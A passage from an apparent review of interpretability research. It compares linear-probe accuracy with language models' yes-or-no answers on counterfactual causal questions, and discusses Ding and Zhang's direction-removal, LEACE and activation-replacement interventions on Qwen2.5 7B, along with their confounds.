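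Palit and colleagues also tried to predict a probe's accuracy from the shape of its graph, using measures such as how densely the features are connected. In Gemma, predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91. This is probably inflated, because they tested on individual layers after training on neighbouring ones, and the graphs of neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features from the middle of the model onwards. In Llama, after they subtracted each concept's average accuracy, the correlation was 0.34, with an interval that included zero.

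### Causal direction and yes-or-no answers

Asking the model directly about the concept avoids the problem of an unrelated next token. Ding and Zhang (2026) did this in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, using questions about cause and effect from the CLadder benchmark. They focused on stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on questions that agree with common sense, tested it on 80 that do not, and compared its predictions with the model's own choice between "Yes" and "No".

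| Model | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96.9% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.1% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 97.5% | 47.5% |

Four other Qwen models gave similar results. The low scores partly reflect a bias towards one answer. DeepSeek answered "Yes" every time, which was correct for 47.5% of the questions.

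The probe may have had an easier task than the model. Each question came with a version that swapped cause and effect, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label partly coincides with the format of the question. A probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67% accuracy on another. They also built stricter questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. The probe was again almost perfect, but Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral also answered these questions correctly. The better-controlled test therefore supports the claim that the activations contain the causal direction, but not the claim that the models' answers don't reflect it.

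Ding and Zhang then intervened on Qwen2.5 7B at layer 27, its last. They used the direction along which the activations for a question and its swapped version differed most, rather than the probe's weights.

Their first intervention removed this direction. On 30 pairs of ordinary questions, the divergence between the model's predictions for the two versions fell by 96.3%. Removing a direction computed in the same way from nonsense stories reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect. The output therefore depends on the removed direction, as expected, because the direction was chosen to contain most of the difference between the paired activations and no later layer could compensate. However, LEACE, which erases all the information about the label that a linear probe could use, reduced the divergence by only 21.6%. Most of the difference between the two predictions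 therefore probably doesn't come from the information that the probe detects.

The second intervention set the activation's component along the same direction to its average for questions that agree with common sense. Accuracy on the 80 difficult questions went from 50.0% to 51.2%, no better than with the control directions, and a larger shift didn't help. With so few questions, the test could have missed a change of up to about ten percentage points. The intervention was also poorly suited to its purpose, because the two averages differed by only about half a standard deviation, and moving towards the average of a mixed set of questions is not the same as moving towards the correct answer. Using the value from each question's swapped version would have been more informative.

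Ding and Zhang also replaced the whole activation on 42 questions the model had answered incorrectly, using activations from ordinary questions it had answered correctly. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% for activations from random questions. But at the last layer, the final token's activation completely determines the next token, so the model was giving the other question's answer, which often happened to be right.

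The form of the question made a much larger difference. For the stories in which one thing did cause another, Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5 7B to choose between an arrow from the cause to the effect and the reverse arrow. It chose correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% when they asked whether the first thing caused the second. The correct arrow was always option A, but a general preference for A can't explain the result, because the model chose A less than 40% of the time when the options were "Yes" and "No" versions of the causal claim. At least for these stories, the model could output the causal direction, but its yes-or-no answers usually didn't reflect it.
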